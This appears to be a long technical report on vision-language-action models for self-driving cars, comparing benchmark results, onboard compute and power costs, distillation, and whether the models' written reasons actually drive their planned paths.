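Waymo held no formal challenge in 2026 but kept the leaderboard open, according to its *Challenges* page. In October, Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, reported a score of 8.135, ahead of the previous published best of 8.079. They used Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 1.5 without changing it, and adjusted how strongly its written reasoning influenced the path. On scenes held back for comparison, this adjustment raised the score by only about 0.07 points. Most of the score therefore came from Alpamayo 1.5 itself, whose training mixes general pre-training, driving data and reinforcement learning.

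*NativeDrive* (November 2026) reports a test score of 7.86, the highest among the methods it lists that do not use reinforcement learning. A version trained to output only actions scored 0.11 lower.

The best published score rose by 0.15 in about a year, a small step on a scale with six usable points. The test also can't show whether a car would get away from a burning vehicle, because five seconds is hardly enough to turn around and the other traffic doesn't react to the predicted path.

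### Written reasons as training data

Nvidia tested more directly whether a car drives better when its model has to write down its reasons. For *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), an earlier version of the model that Seo and Joa used, the company used people and software to label 700,000 video clips with "chains of causation". Each label names a driving decision and what in the scene caused it, such as stopping because of a sign and giving way because another car arrived first. Nvidia complained that earlier datasets gave vague advice to be cautious, or listed "reasons" such as sunny weather that had not caused anything. The finished model writes its reasons, and a separate decoder then generates a path covering about six seconds.

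Nvidia compared two versions of a driving model that started from the same base model and trained on the same clips. One learned only the paths, while the other also learned the reasons for them. Nvidia measured error as the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of six predictions. Learning the reasons cut this error from 0.994 to 0.868 metres in difficult scenes, or about 13%, and by about 5% in ordinary scenes. A third version, which learned to name the manoeuvre without giving reasons, had an error of 0.928 metres in difficult scenes, so about half of the gain there came from naming the manoeuvre.

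Nvidia then tested the models in 75 difficult 20-second closed-loop scenes. The version with reasons left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the version without. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, which Nvidia's summary presents as a 25% reduction. Both figures have margins of error of two or three percentage points, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The average distance between events that were the car's own fault barely changed, at 0.86 and 0.87 kilometres. The model also drove a test car through city traffic without human intervention, which shows that it can run in a real vehicle but gives little indication of how often it would fail.

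*OpenLongTail* (2026) later tested both generations of the model on long-tail events in the same simulator. Alpamayo-R1 collided in about 59% of cases and Alpamayo 1.5 in about 61%. Some of the category rates, such as exactly 100% with cyclists and 33.3% with unusual vehicles, suggest that each category had only a handful of scenes. The small gap between the two models is therefore not meaningful, but both collided too often to drive alone in such scenes.

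Gao and colleagues also used better labels, and they split the task between two models. In SteerVLA, the first model examines the scene and writes a detailed instruction, such as "accelerate and make a wide left turn, cautiously monitoring the junction", and the second turns the instruction into a path. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a general model, wrote the training instructions from recorded drives but is not part of SteerVLA.

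SteerVLA achieved a driving score of 90.71 on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short closed-loop routes in the CARLA driving simulator. SimLingo, the strongest earlier system in the comparison, scored 85.94. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. On 11 kinds of long-tail scenario, SteerVLA's average lead was 8.04 points, with especially large gains at construction sites, accidents and blocked junctions.

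Splitting the work between two models accounted for 2.87 points of the overall gain, and the richer labels accounted for the other 1.90. General pre-training alone can't explain the difference, because SimLingo and both of SteerVLA's models start from the same small vision-language model. But SteerVLA uses two copies, so it has about twice as many parameters, and none of the comparisons tests a model without the pre-training. Each decision also took 2.51 seconds to compute, which is harmless in a simulator but would be unsafe on a road.

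### Size, driving data and reinforcement learning

Other changes that have little to do with general knowledge can improve driving as much as written reasons do. The comparisons below come from *Alpamayo-R1* and *Orion-Lite* (Gu, Cavagnero and Dubbelman, 2026). *Orion-Lite* lists Bench2Drive scores for ORION, a driving model that contains a language model.

| What changed | Comparison | Result | Source |
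|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.5 billion and 7 billion | Path error 11% lower | *Alpamayo-R1* |
| Parameters | ORION with 0.5 billion and 7 billion | Driving score 72.9 and 77.7 | Gu and colleagues |
| Driving data | 100,000 and 2 million clips | Path error 14% lower | *Alpamayo-R1* |
| Reinforcement learning | Same model before and after | Close encounters 6.9% and 3.7% | *Alpamayo-R1* |
| Reinforcement learning | Small ORION, and MindDrive, a related model of the same size | Driving score 72.9 and 78.0 | Gu and colleagues |

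These comparisons aren't fully controlled. For example, Nvidia's smallest model used a different image encoder from the larger ones, so size was not the only change. The gain from more data also levelled off. Nvidia's error was 0.880 metres with 500,000 clips and 0.874 metres with four times as many. In the ORION family, reinforcement learning made up for using a language model 14 times smaller.

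Gu and colleagues replaced ORION's 7-billion-parameter language model with a 0.1-billion-parameter network that processes no text. They trained it partly on recorded paths and partly to imitate the internal signals that the language model had sent to the planner. The small network scored 80.6, compared with 77.7 for the full ORION.

The small network inherited a good deal from the language model, so its results do not show that driving never needed one. In a separate comparison without the imitation, Gu and colleagues varied the image encoder, which turns camera pictures into numbers. A general-purpose encoder scored 54.3 as supplied and 72.4 after training on driving. The encoder that had trained alongside ORION's language model scored 77.4. It therefore carried something useful from the language model's training into a system without one. This may have been knowledge of the world or simply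 more driving practice, since the encoder had been through both kinds of training.

The 2.9-point lead over ORION is also uncertain, because Gu and colleagues report 77.4 in one comparison and 73.9 in another for what appears to be the same set-up, a difference larger than the lead. They recommend adding more long-tail scenes to Bench2Drive to test whether driving needs a language model's reasoning. This seems right, because a test that mainly rewards quick reactions will favour a network that reacts quickly.

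### General knowledge with the same planner

In *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems*, Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closest to isolating general knowledge. They built two driving systems with the same planner, planner training schedule and driving scenes. One processed camera images with a vision-language model, and the other used a network trained only on images. On NAVSIM, which scores planned paths in real recorded scenes, the version with the vision-language model scored 90.80 out of 100 and the best image-only version scored 88.88.

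The results for individual scenes are more useful than the average. The two versions scored about the same in most scenes, but Ang and colleagues picked out 279 in which one version did very well and the other failed almost completely, and sorted them by type.

| Type of scene | Scenes | Vision-language version won |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lane keeping | 92 | 37 |
| Junctions where meaning matters | 78 | 58 |
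| Curves, merges and ramps | 38 | 23 |
| Narrow or unclear road edges | 44 | 34 |
| Work zones and cones | 15 | 12 |
| Hidden or crowded surroundings | 12 | 12 |

The vision-language version did better than the other version in 139 of the 187 complicated scenes but worse in most of the simple ones. This would be expected if general knowledge helps with meaning but adds little to geometry. Always choosing the better of the two paths would have scored 93.58, so each version had abilities the other lacked.

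Ang and colleagues note that they compared two practical ways of building a system and did not equalise the pre-training. In the main comparison, the vision-language model had been adapted to driving before the planner's training began, so some of its advantage may come from the extra driving training. Other results also suggest that general knowledge alone isn't enough. *DriveWorld-VLA* (2026) performed worse when its developers skipped the driving-specific preparation of the vision-language model or kept that model's parameters fixed. In Nvidia's tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained further on physical tasks, including driving, scored 66.2% on questions about street scenes, against 62.2% for the best general model in the comparison.

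Builders don't have to run the general model all the time. Ang and colleagues made a combined system that uses the image-only model by default and calls the larger vision-language model only when the image-only model's predicted score is poor. It called the larger model in about 15% of scenes and scored 91.00, slightly better than using the larger model every time. In *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2026) sort driving models by how they use language. Some use it only during training, some reason in numbers instead of words, some call a language model when a scene requires it, and some run one on every frame. They find that small models that use language sparingly can match or beat much larger ones.

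But calling a model on demand works only if the system detects that the scene is difficult. The fast network could rate a scene with a burning vehicle as easy because the lane beside it is clear. The trigger therefore has to respond to unfamiliar appearance as well as difficult geometry, and builders should test it separately on scenes like this one.

### Removing the written reasons

If a model's written reasons carry its general knowledge into its driving, removing the text should make the driving worse. Seo and Joa tested this on Alpamayo 1.5, whose decoder builds a path in small steps. At each step they calculated the direction in which the decoder would move the path with the text, *v*₁, and without it, *v*₀. They then used

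*v* = *v*₀ + *w*(*v*₁ − *v*₀).

With *w* = 0 the text has no influence, with *w* = 1 the model works as Nvidia built it, and values in between reduce the text's influence.

In 300 closed-loop scenes of ten seconds each, the model passed 243 without the text and 252 with it, and at-fault collisions fell from 21 to 13. The text seems to help, although with one run per scene, a difference of nine passes could be due to chance. Setting *w* separately for each step, using small networks that had learned when to rely on the text, raised passes to 262 and cut at-fault collisions to seven. In one example, the reasoning includes a lane change that isn't possible in the scene, and the unmodified model follows it and leaves the recorded path.

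When Seo and Joa evaluated planned paths only by comparing them with recorded ones, removing the text slightly improved the result. A developer who relied on that comparison would have drawn the opposite conclusion from someone who used the closed-loop test.

Results on SimLingo were also mixed. *BLUE* (2026) compares SimLingo's driving on Bench2Drive with and without generated text, and finds a difference on only a small fraction of routes, where the text either helped or harmed a great deal. *BLUE* estimates that using text only where it helps would raise the success rate by more than 10%.

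Other researchers changed the reasoning text instead of removing it. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), contradictory reasons had almost no effect on Alpamayo 1.5's path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) found that the link between reasoning and action was often weak in four driving models. General knowledge can't affect driving through text that has little effect on the path, but it may still act through the model's image processing, as the results of Ang and colleagues suggest.

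A model can also score better without understanding the scene. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that some models do well on driving tests using only the car's own motion and the navigation instruction. To check whether a model uses its knowledge of fire, a builder should therefore run the same scene with and without the flames and compare the resulting paths. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise recommends judging a model's language by whether it leads to safer driving, since a good explanation doesn't guarantee safe control.

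### What the companies are betting on

Nvidia and Waymo both use general models, but in different roles. In Nvidia's design, one model processes the scene and generates written reasoning that feeds directly into the path. Nvidia argues that reasoning should help determine how the vehicle drives, not just describe it. In Waymo's design, a decoder combines the outputs of a vision-language model and a fast encoder, which supplies the precise geometry.

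Nvidia's and Waymo's business models may partly explain their different designs. Nvidia supplies other developers, so it benefits from a design that accepts any off-the-shelf vision-language model and that outsiders can adapt, as Seo and Joa did. Waymo runs its own fleet and can build every part to fit its own sensors.

Waymo and Nvidia agree that a language model shouldn't write out the path itself. Nvidia compared a model that produced the path as a series of tokens, the way a chatbot produces words, with one of the same size that used a specialised decoder. The decoder raised the distance between at-fault events in simulation from 0.59 to 1.27 kilometres, and the share of paths with comfortable acceleration from 44% to 97%. This is good evidence for Waymo's complaint about spatial awareness, especially since Nvidia has a competing design.

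Companies disagree more sharply about sensors. Elon Musk argues that roads suit eyes and brains, which favours Tesla's use of cameras and neural networks. Nvidia's experiments with Alpamayo-R1 used only two front-facing cameras, although the vehicles that recorded the data had seven. Waymo answers that its more than 200 million driverless miles show that safe service at scale also needs lidar and radar. This record shows that Waymo's combination can work, but not that a car with fewer sensors would fail. Extra sensors also wouldn't solve the burning-vehicle case, since lidar measures the shape of the burning car and the empty lane without indicating that driving past is a bad idea.

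Waymo also warns that improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver is a "false summit", because human supervisors handle strange situations before the system has to. This is a fair concern about the data such a system collects, but it applies to any of the four designs.

### Matching the design to the job

No experiment covered here compares all four designs with the same data and computing budget, so the choice depends partly on the job. The most important considerations are how often the vehicle must understand what a scene means, whether a person is monitoring it, and whether it can safely stop and wait. For a driverless car in a city, the evidence favours using knowledge from a general model and a specialised component to plan the path.

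| Job | Design that suits it | Why | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle on a fixed loop at walking pace | Separate modules | Few kinds of situation, faults are easy to trace, and stopping is usually safe | Hazards that have no label |
| Steering and speed control with a driver watching | End-to-end network trained on driving | Mostly geometry, and the driver can deal with meaning | Odd behaviour in unfamiliar scenes, with little time for the driver to react |
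| Robotaxi across a city | Driving model with borrowed knowledge | Needs both quick reactions and an understanding of strange scenes | A general part that responds too late, or a trigger that never calls it |
| Describing and sorting recordings at the office | General vision-language model used directly | Broad knowledge matters most, and there is no deadline | Confident mistakes that end up in the training data |
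| Driving alone on public roads | Not a general vision-language model by itself, on present evidence | Knows a great deal but is slow and imprecise about space | Good explanations mistaken for good driving |

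## Working out the cost of a large model on board

Even a driving model that only borrows general knowledge can be too large for the computer in a car. For each vehicle, the builder has to account for delay, memory, memory bandwidth (how fast the chip can read its memory), power, heat and the price of the chip. Training, labelling and retesting after each change are company-wide costs, so they are lower per vehicle in a larger fleet. A faster chip cuts the delay but usually draws more power. A smaller model reduces nearly all of these demands but may lose the knowledge that made the model useful.

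### Delay in metres

At 30 metres a second (about 67 mph), a car covers 3 metres in 0.1 seconds and 60 metres in 2 seconds. Nvidia gives 0.1 seconds as the typical limit for real-time driving. Several research groups have published response times that can be compared with this limit. *DriveWAM* (2026) presents a model that generates a path and a short video of the road ahead, and *Trailblazer-F* (2026) speeds up that model and another, SimWAM, on a computer mounted in a vehicle.

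| Model | Computer | Response time | Distance at 30 m/s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1, path only | Workstation card | 0.03 s | 0.9 m | *Alpamayo-R1* |
| Alpamayo-R1 with written reasons | Workstation card | 0.10 s | 3 m | *Alpamayo-R1* |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Data-centre card | 0.90 s | 27 m | *DriveWAM* |
| SimWAM, before and after speed-up | Vehicle computer | 1.71 s and 0.87 s | 51 m and 26 m | *Trailblazer-F* |
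| DriveWAM, before and after speed-up | Vehicle computer | 5.11 s and 3.73 s | 153 m and 112 m | *Trailblazer-F* |

These distances are minimums, because the brakes also take time to act. Only times measured on a workstation card fall within Nvidia's limit. Writing the reasons took 70 of Alpamayo-R1's 99 milliseconds, for 40 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When Nvidia had the model write out the path as tokens too, the total rose to 312 milliseconds, in which the car would travel about 9 metres.

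### Decisions that can wait

A slow answer is still useful if the car can stop after receiving it. For a stationary hazard at distance *d*, a car at speed *v* that brakes at rate *a* can wait at most

*t* = (*d* − *v*²/2*a*) / *v*.

With firm braking of 6 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 metres a second needs 75 metres to stop. If it first detects a burning vehicle 200 metres away, it can wait 4.2 seconds for a model's output before braking. At 100 metres it has 0.8 seconds, slightly less than Alpamayo 1.5 takes to respond. On a city street at 13 metres a second, a hazard 40 metres away leaves 2 seconds.

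The minivan with the loose load involves both kinds of decision. The car can take several seconds to decide to keep a longer gap behind it, but must brake immediately if a ladder is already sliding out. A slow model therefore helps most before an emergency, by making the car more careful.

DriveWAM takes advantage of this by running a general vision-language model once every four seconds to guide the rest of the system, which takes 125 milliseconds on a data-centre card. At 30 metres a second, the car travels 120 metres between the model's answers, so the faster part has to handle a hazard that appears just after an answer. Waymo's fast-and-slow design divides the work in the same way.

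### Memory speed

To write one token, a language model has to read nearly all its parameters from memory. If the parameters take up *S* gigabytes and the chip reads *B* gigabytes a second, writing *n* tokens one after another takes at least

*nS* / *B* seconds.

The table applies this to 40 tokens, the length of the reasons Alpamayo-R1 gives. HW3 and AI4 are two generations of Tesla's driving computer, AGX Thor is an Nvidia computer for robots and vehicles, and the RTX 5090 is a desktop graphics card.

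| Chip | Bandwidth | 1 GB model | 20 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HW3, actual | about 28 GB/s | 1.4 s | 29 s |
| HW3, as announced | 68 GB/s | 0.6 s | 12 s |
| AI4 | 224 GB/s | 0.2 s | 3.6 s |
| AGX Thor | 273 GB/s | 0.15 s | 2.9 s |
| RTX 5090 | 1,792 GB/s | 0.02 s | 0.45 s |

Twenty gigabytes is a realistic size for an onboard model. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the 10-billion-parameter version of Alpamayo-R1 needs 21.52 gigabytes of memory, while common consumer graphics cards hold 12 to 16. Its method moves parts of the model in and out of the card's memory as the model runs, which saves space but adds delay.

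The table also suggests that Nvidia's 99 milliseconds probably applies to a much smaller version of the model. The workstation card in that test reads memory about as fast as the RTX 5090, so a 20-gigabyte model would need at least 0.45 seconds for 40 tokens, over six times what Nvidia measured. A builder should ask for the response time of the exact model that will go into the car, measured on the car's own computer.

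*End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) makes a fuller estimate for a rover. For each block of the model, it takes the longer of the time to do the arithmetic and the time to move the data, then adds up the results. This gives 108 milliseconds for the RTX 5090 and 340 for the AGX Thor. Thor can do slightly more arithmetic per second, but it reads memory less than a sixth as fast. Both times are theoretical minimums, and the measured time on the RTX 5090 was 225 milliseconds. If Thor exceeded its minimum by the same factor, it would take about 0.7 seconds.

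### Watts and range

The rover paper lists a maximum power draw of 130 watts for the AGX Thor and 575 watts for the RTX 5090. Without either computer, an electric car with a 62.5 kilowatt-hour battery that uses 250 watt-hours per mile would have a range of 250 miles. A computer that draws *P* watts adds *P*/*v* watt-hours per mile at a speed of *v* miles an hour.

| Average speed | 130 W computer | 575 W computer |
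|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 2.5% of consumption, 6 miles lost | 10% of consumption, 26 miles lost |
| 60 mph | 0.9% of consumption, 2 miles lost | 3.7% of consumption, 9 miles lost |

The loss is greater in the city because the computer uses energy by the hour, while the motors use it mostly by the mile. A robotaxi in slow traffic, or waiting with its computer on, is about the worst case. A backup computer would double these figures if both computers ran at full power, and cooling would add to them, since nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat.

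Drawing 130 watts for 16 hours a day adds about 40 cents to the daily electricity bill, at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Losing a tenth of the range costs more, because a taxi earns nothing while it charges.

Tesla faces the same problem with its next chips, AI5 and AI6. They reportedly draw so much power that they could reduce a car's range, and Tesla is looking into lower-power versions for cars, according to WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026). *Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips* (Lee, 2026) reports Elon Musk's claim that AI5 could deliver two to three times the performance per watt of Nvidia's products, at perhaps 10% of the cost. These statements are compatible, because a more efficient chip still draws more power if it does far more work.

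### Distillation

Developers can avoid many of these drawbacks by distilling the model. They first train a large "teacher" model that doesn't have to run on board. They then run it on many scenes, save its outputs, and train a small "student" model to reproduce them. The student can learn more this way than from recordings alone, because a recording shows only that one driver slowed down, whereas the teacher might assign a probability of 70% to slowing down, 25% to changing lanes and 5% to carrying on.

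Waymo distils large teacher models into smaller students for all three of its main systems: the driving software, the simulator and the Critic, which reviews driving. The teachers are too big to run in the car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles in a data centre. Waymo says the students keep the teachers' superior performance, but it doesn't publish how much they lose.

Training a small model to imitate a large one can preserve average ability very well. Gu and colleagues trained a small network partly to imitate a language model 70 times its size, and it drove slightly better in simulation than the original system. Whether such training preserves the ability to handle rare cases as well is much less certain, and there are reasons to expect that it doesn't. The small model has fewer parameters than the large one, and training on ordinary recordings rewards it for using them on common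 scenes.

An average over all scenes would barely show the damage. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is rare, and the student matches its teacher in 99.9% of ordinary scenes but only 60% of rare ones. It then matches the teacher in 99.86% of all scenes, compared with 99.9% if it did as well in rare scenes as in ordinary ones.

*FlashDrive* (2026), a different kind of efficiency method, gives a hint of this. It cuts Alpamayo 1's latency from 704 to 155 milliseconds. The average error of a single predicted path improved from 1.87 to 1.66 metres, but the error of the best of six predictions worsened from 0.80 to 0.91 metres. The faster model may therefore be producing a narrower range of paths. An unusual but correct response is more likely to be the model's fifth prediction than its first. Neither error was measured on rare scenes alone, so this is weak evidence.

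A builder can test this by running the teacher and student models on the same rare scenes and reporting the gap in their performance separately from the average. If the gap is large, the distillation needs more rare scenes, including simulated ones.

### Four million computers already on the road

A company can replace the model a car runs overnight, but the computer usually stays in the car for the life of the car. Tesla began installing its HW3 computer in 2019 and told buyers that their cars had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. About four million cars have HW3.

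In April 2026, Musk said on an earnings call that HW3 "simply does not have the capability" to drive unsupervised, and called memory bandwidth the "choke point", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Confirms HW3 Lacks Unsupervised FSD Capability* (2026). He offered customers who had bought the self-driving package a discounted trade-in or a hardware upgrade. Tesla planned to do the upgrades in small urban factories, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made an admission about Tesla*.

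At Tesla's shareholder meeting in December, Musk gave a new explanation. According to WinFuture, which relays a report by Electrek, he said a fault in the chip's network controller, in a part of the design that came from another company, had cut HW3's effective bandwidth to an eighth of AI4's. Tesla had intended it to be about a third. Musk didn't say when Tesla learned of the fault. He now offers an unspecified discount on a new car, but announced no replacement of the old computers.

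The fault widened the gap, but HW3 would have fallen behind AI4 without it. At its announced speed, HW3 would read memory about 2.4 times as fast as it does now, and AI4 would still be 3.3 times faster. Tesla already maintains two lines of software, version 15 for AI4 and a cut-down "v14 Lite" for HW3. In *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping*, Lambert (2026) reports an owner's claim that the Lite version drove over a log at 32 mph without stopping. One would expect such a failure if compression had made the software worse at handling rare cases, but a single incident can't establish that it did, especially without a test of the full version on the same log.

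AI4 may run into the same problem. It has 32 gigabytes of memory, half as much as Nvidia's Orin, and Tesla planned an upgrade to 64 (Electrek, 2026). By June, Tesla's newest software had filled AI4's memory, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：特斯拉AI6芯片有望创下单块晶圆可用算力的纪录* (2026). Musk nevertheless said in November that cars will stay on AI4 and AI5 will go to Tesla's humanoid robot, because AI4 is "enough to solve superhuman driving" (Faisal, 2026, *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car*). He may be right this time, but Tesla made a similar promise about HW3, and customers' AI4 cars still need a driver to watch them.

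Replacing computers later can cost far more than building spare capacity into the car at the start. At an assumed $1,000 per car, new computers for all four million HW3 cars would cost $4 billion. Limiting the offer to the estimated 300,000 owners who bought the self-driving package would cut that to $300 million. A builder who expects models to grow should at least make the computer easy to swap and provide enough power and cooling for its successor.

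### In the car, in a data centre or only in training

A company can also keep the large model out of the car and either send it questions over a mobile connection or use it only to prepare the car's own software.

| Where the large model runs | Advantage | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| In the vehicle | Works without a signal | Has to fit the installed computer |
| In a data centre | Can be very large, and the company can replace it without touching the cars | Needs a connection, and its delay varies |
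| Only in training | Adds no delay, power or hardware to the car | The car keeps only what its own software learned |

Running the large model in a data centre suits only decisions that can wait. Using it only in training is the cheapest of the three options per car, and distillation makes this the natural starting point. If tests show that the student model fails on rare scenes that the teacher handles, the builder has a reason to pay for a larger model on board.

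Falling prices favour the two options outside the car. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a query that costs a dollar today would cost about 8 cents in a year and less than a cent in two. Labelling recordings with a general model would also get cheaper.

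Cars benefit less directly from cheaper queries. If prices fall because small models learn to do what large ones did, the same ability will eventually fit on an older computer. But cheaper queries don't add bandwidth to a chip already in a car, shorten the car's braking distance or improve a mobile signal. They also do little to reduce the cost of collecting real driving data or testing on roads.

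### Costs that the fleet shares

Nvidia's data for Alpamayo-R1 consisted of 80,000 hours of driving in more than 1,700 cities. At an assumed $50 an hour for a car and driver, recording it would cost $4 million. Labelling the reasons in 700,000 clips by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 58,000 hours, which helps explain why Nvidia had software do part of the work. Reinforcement learning also required too much computation to run on every scene, because the model has to attempt each one several times, so Nvidia gave priority to scenes in which the model's preferences differed from the reward.

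Testing is a recurring cost because a new model, a faster way of running it or a new chip can change how the car drives, as FlashDrive's two error figures show. A company with two generations of computer on the road has to test each release on both. Skipping these tests is risky, as Waymo's school bus fault showed.

### Breaking even against human help

A car that can't interpret a scene can often ask a remote person, so a large model on board has to be worth more than the requests it saves. Let *C* be the extra hardware cost per car, *D* the number of days it lasts, *E* the daily cost of electricity, *F* the yearly cost of training, labelling and testing, *N* the number of cars and *H* the cost of one request. The model pays for itself if it saves each car at least

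*r* = (*C*/*D* + *E* + *F*/365*N*) / *H*

requests a day.

All figures in this example are invented. The hardware costs $5,000 and lasts five years, the electricity costs 42 cents a day, and training, labelling and testing cost $20 million a year. Each request takes three minutes of a person's time at $40 an hour, or $2. The last column adds $3 per request for the passenger's wait and the delay to other traffic.

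| Cars | Daily cost per car | Requests to save per day at $2 | At $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | $140 | 70 | 28 |
| 4,000 | $17 | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| 40,000 | $4.50 | 2.3 | 0.9 |

Fleet size affects the break-even point most. If a cheaper chip cut the hardware cost to $500, as Musk's 10% figure for AI5 might suggest, the break-even at $2 would fall only from 8.4 requests a day to 7.2 for 4,000 cars, but by more than half, to about one, for 40,000. The price of the car also matters. Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi costs $30,000, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, so a $5,000 computer would add a sixth to its price.

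The comparison with human help also overstates the benefit of the on-board model. A request that can wait for a person can usually wait for a data centre, where a large model could answer many such requests without new hardware in the cars. As queries to that model get cheaper, avoiding requests for remote help becomes a weaker reason to put a large model on board.

A better reason to carry a large model on board is that some hazards leave no time to ask anyone. Suppose a serious crash costs $5 million, each car drives 150 miles a day, and the model prevents one such crash every 100 million miles. The expected saving is $7.50 per car per day, which is more than the model's daily cost per car in a fleet of 40,000 and a little under half of it in a fleet of 4,000. If the model instead causes one extra crash every 100 million miles, the company loses $7.50 per car per day on top of what it paid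 for the model.

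## Keeping a large model's behaviour predictable

A large model on board can prevent crashes or cause them, and its makers need to know which before it drives. Their control over the vehicle depends on whether they can predict what it will do, find out why it did something, change one behaviour without disturbing others, and stop it.

| Test | Separate modules | Large network trained only to drive | General model that drives |
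|---|---|---|---|
| Say in advance what it will do | Often, in situations the engineers listed | Only by running it on many scenes | Only by running it on many scenes, and it can fail in more ways |
| Find out why it did something | Usually, by checking which module went wrong | Partly, if it also outputs objects and lanes | It can write a reason, but the reason may not match the path |
| Change one behaviour | Edit one module, then check the others | Retrain and retest everything | Retrain and retest everything, and again when the supplier changes the base model |
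| Stop it | A separate component can brake | Same | Same, if the model controls nothing else |

Modules do better on the first three tests, but not perfectly. In Waymo's school bus recall, for example, an update to the prediction software triggered an older rule that nobody had changed. The ability to stop a vehicle depends much less on the type of model. Switching off a car at 60 mph is unsafe, so a component that doesn't rely on the model has to stop it.

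General models can explain themselves in words, which seems to be an advantage over networks that can't, but this helps only if the explanations are true.

### What CausalDriveBench measured

*CausalDriveBench*, from September 2026, tests whether models can identify which things in a scene affect the car. For example, a car might be crossing a junction on green while a pedestrian waits by the crossing and another car is parked at the roadside. The green light is an "active" cause, because the car would not be going without it. The pedestrian is "dormant", because the car would brake if they stepped into the road. The parked car is a "distractor", visible but irrelevant.

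A thing is active if removing it from the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is dormant if it isn't active but could become active through a single physically possible change within half a second. All other visible road users are distractors.

The scenes come from nuScenes, a set of recordings made in Boston and Singapore. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a graph of causes for each scene. People reviewed every graph and corrected 46% of them, most often by reclassifying a supposed cause as a distractor. The team then derived 7,285 questions. About five-sixths are yes-or-no questions, and the rest have four options. Some are about what is affecting the car now. Others are about what would happen if the light turned red, or whether the car would still have gone if it had been red. Annotators who had not reviewed the scenes answered 365 of the questions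 and disagreed with the official answer to three.

Random guessing would get 45.8% right. The table also gives the average distance between each model's planned path and the recorded one over three seconds.

| Model | Type | Questions right | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | General | 70.6% | 1.79 m |
| ImpromptuVLA | Driving | 69.3% | 1.27 m |
| Qwen3-VL | General | 66.0% | 3.68 m |
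| OpenREAD | Driving | 63.8% | 3.97 m |
| InternVL-3.5 | General | 62.9% | 7.71 m |
| ORION | Driving | 57.3% | 8.10 m |
| UniDrive-VLA | Driving | 54.9% | 0.68 m |
| RecogDrive | Driving | 54.3% | 1.19 m |
| SafeAuto | Driving | 49.4% | 5.43 m |
| WiseAD | Driving | 39.4% | 2.91 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Driving | 36.9% | 1.31 m |
| SimLingo | Driving | 34.0% | 4.65 m |
| OmniDrive | Driving | 24.1% | 5.39 m |

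Answer quality is only weakly related to path accuracy. The correlation between the last two columns is −0.1, where −1 would mean that path error fell steadily as answers improved. UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths but came seventh on the questions, and Alpamayo 1.5 came fourth on paths and eleventh on questions.

With only 13 models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The four scores below chance may also partly reflect formatting errors, because the team counted answers in the wrong format as wrong. OmniDrive got no answers right on some kinds of multiple-choice question, which suggests it had trouble with the format as well as with reasoning about causes.

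The team also created 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes, such as the same junction with a red light. Some models barely changed their paths, some swerved wildly and some defaulted to stopping. WiseAD, one of the four models that scored below chance on the questions, was an exception and adjusted its path in proportion to the change.

Four of the driving models share a base with one of the general models, and each scored between 2 and 34 points lower than its general counterpart. Alpamayo 1.5 lost the most. The team blames the training rewards, since the loss was smallest where developers had rewarded correct answers separately from driving. Four pairs are too few to establish this, but they suggest that a builder who chooses a general model for its knowledge should test that knowledge again after training the model to drive.

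### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

Comparing models can't show whether any one model's path depends on the reasons it gives. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* compared the direction a model wrote that it would move, left or right, with the side its path ended on. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched its text in 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA's matched in 187 of 202. Some of Alpamayo's mismatches may be harmless, because a vehicle that moves slightly right on a left-hand bend can still end up on the left.

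AutoVLA's text usually agrees with its path, which makes the model look trustworthy, but the path depends little on what the text says. When the researchers rewrote the model's stated decision, the path moved at most about a tenth as far as when they blanked the cameras. Deleting the text moved it up to a quarter as far. The text and path probably both follow from the same images and route instruction. Alpamayo 1.5's text agreed less with its path, but rewriting it had more effect, moving the path up to about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

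After a crash, a log entry such as "slow down for the pedestrian" shows what the model wrote but is only weak evidence of why the car moved as it did. To find the cause, investigators have to rerun the scene without the pedestrian, as in the test with and without flames.

The model's written reasons can still help detect unsafe plans. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 reasons that Alpamayo 1.5 wrote in simulations built from real drives, and judged 100 of them reliable. In 26 of those 100 cases, the path did not match the reason. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A monitor that compares the text with the path could therefore catch some dangerous plans, although the best automatic one they built raised many false alarms.

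### Training reasons and paths to agree

Some researchers reply that the mismatch is a training fault that developers can fix. In *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026), the model chooses one of four commitments (stop, slow down, keep speed or speed up) with a target, such as the speed to reach. A second part of the model then plans a path to carry out the commitment.

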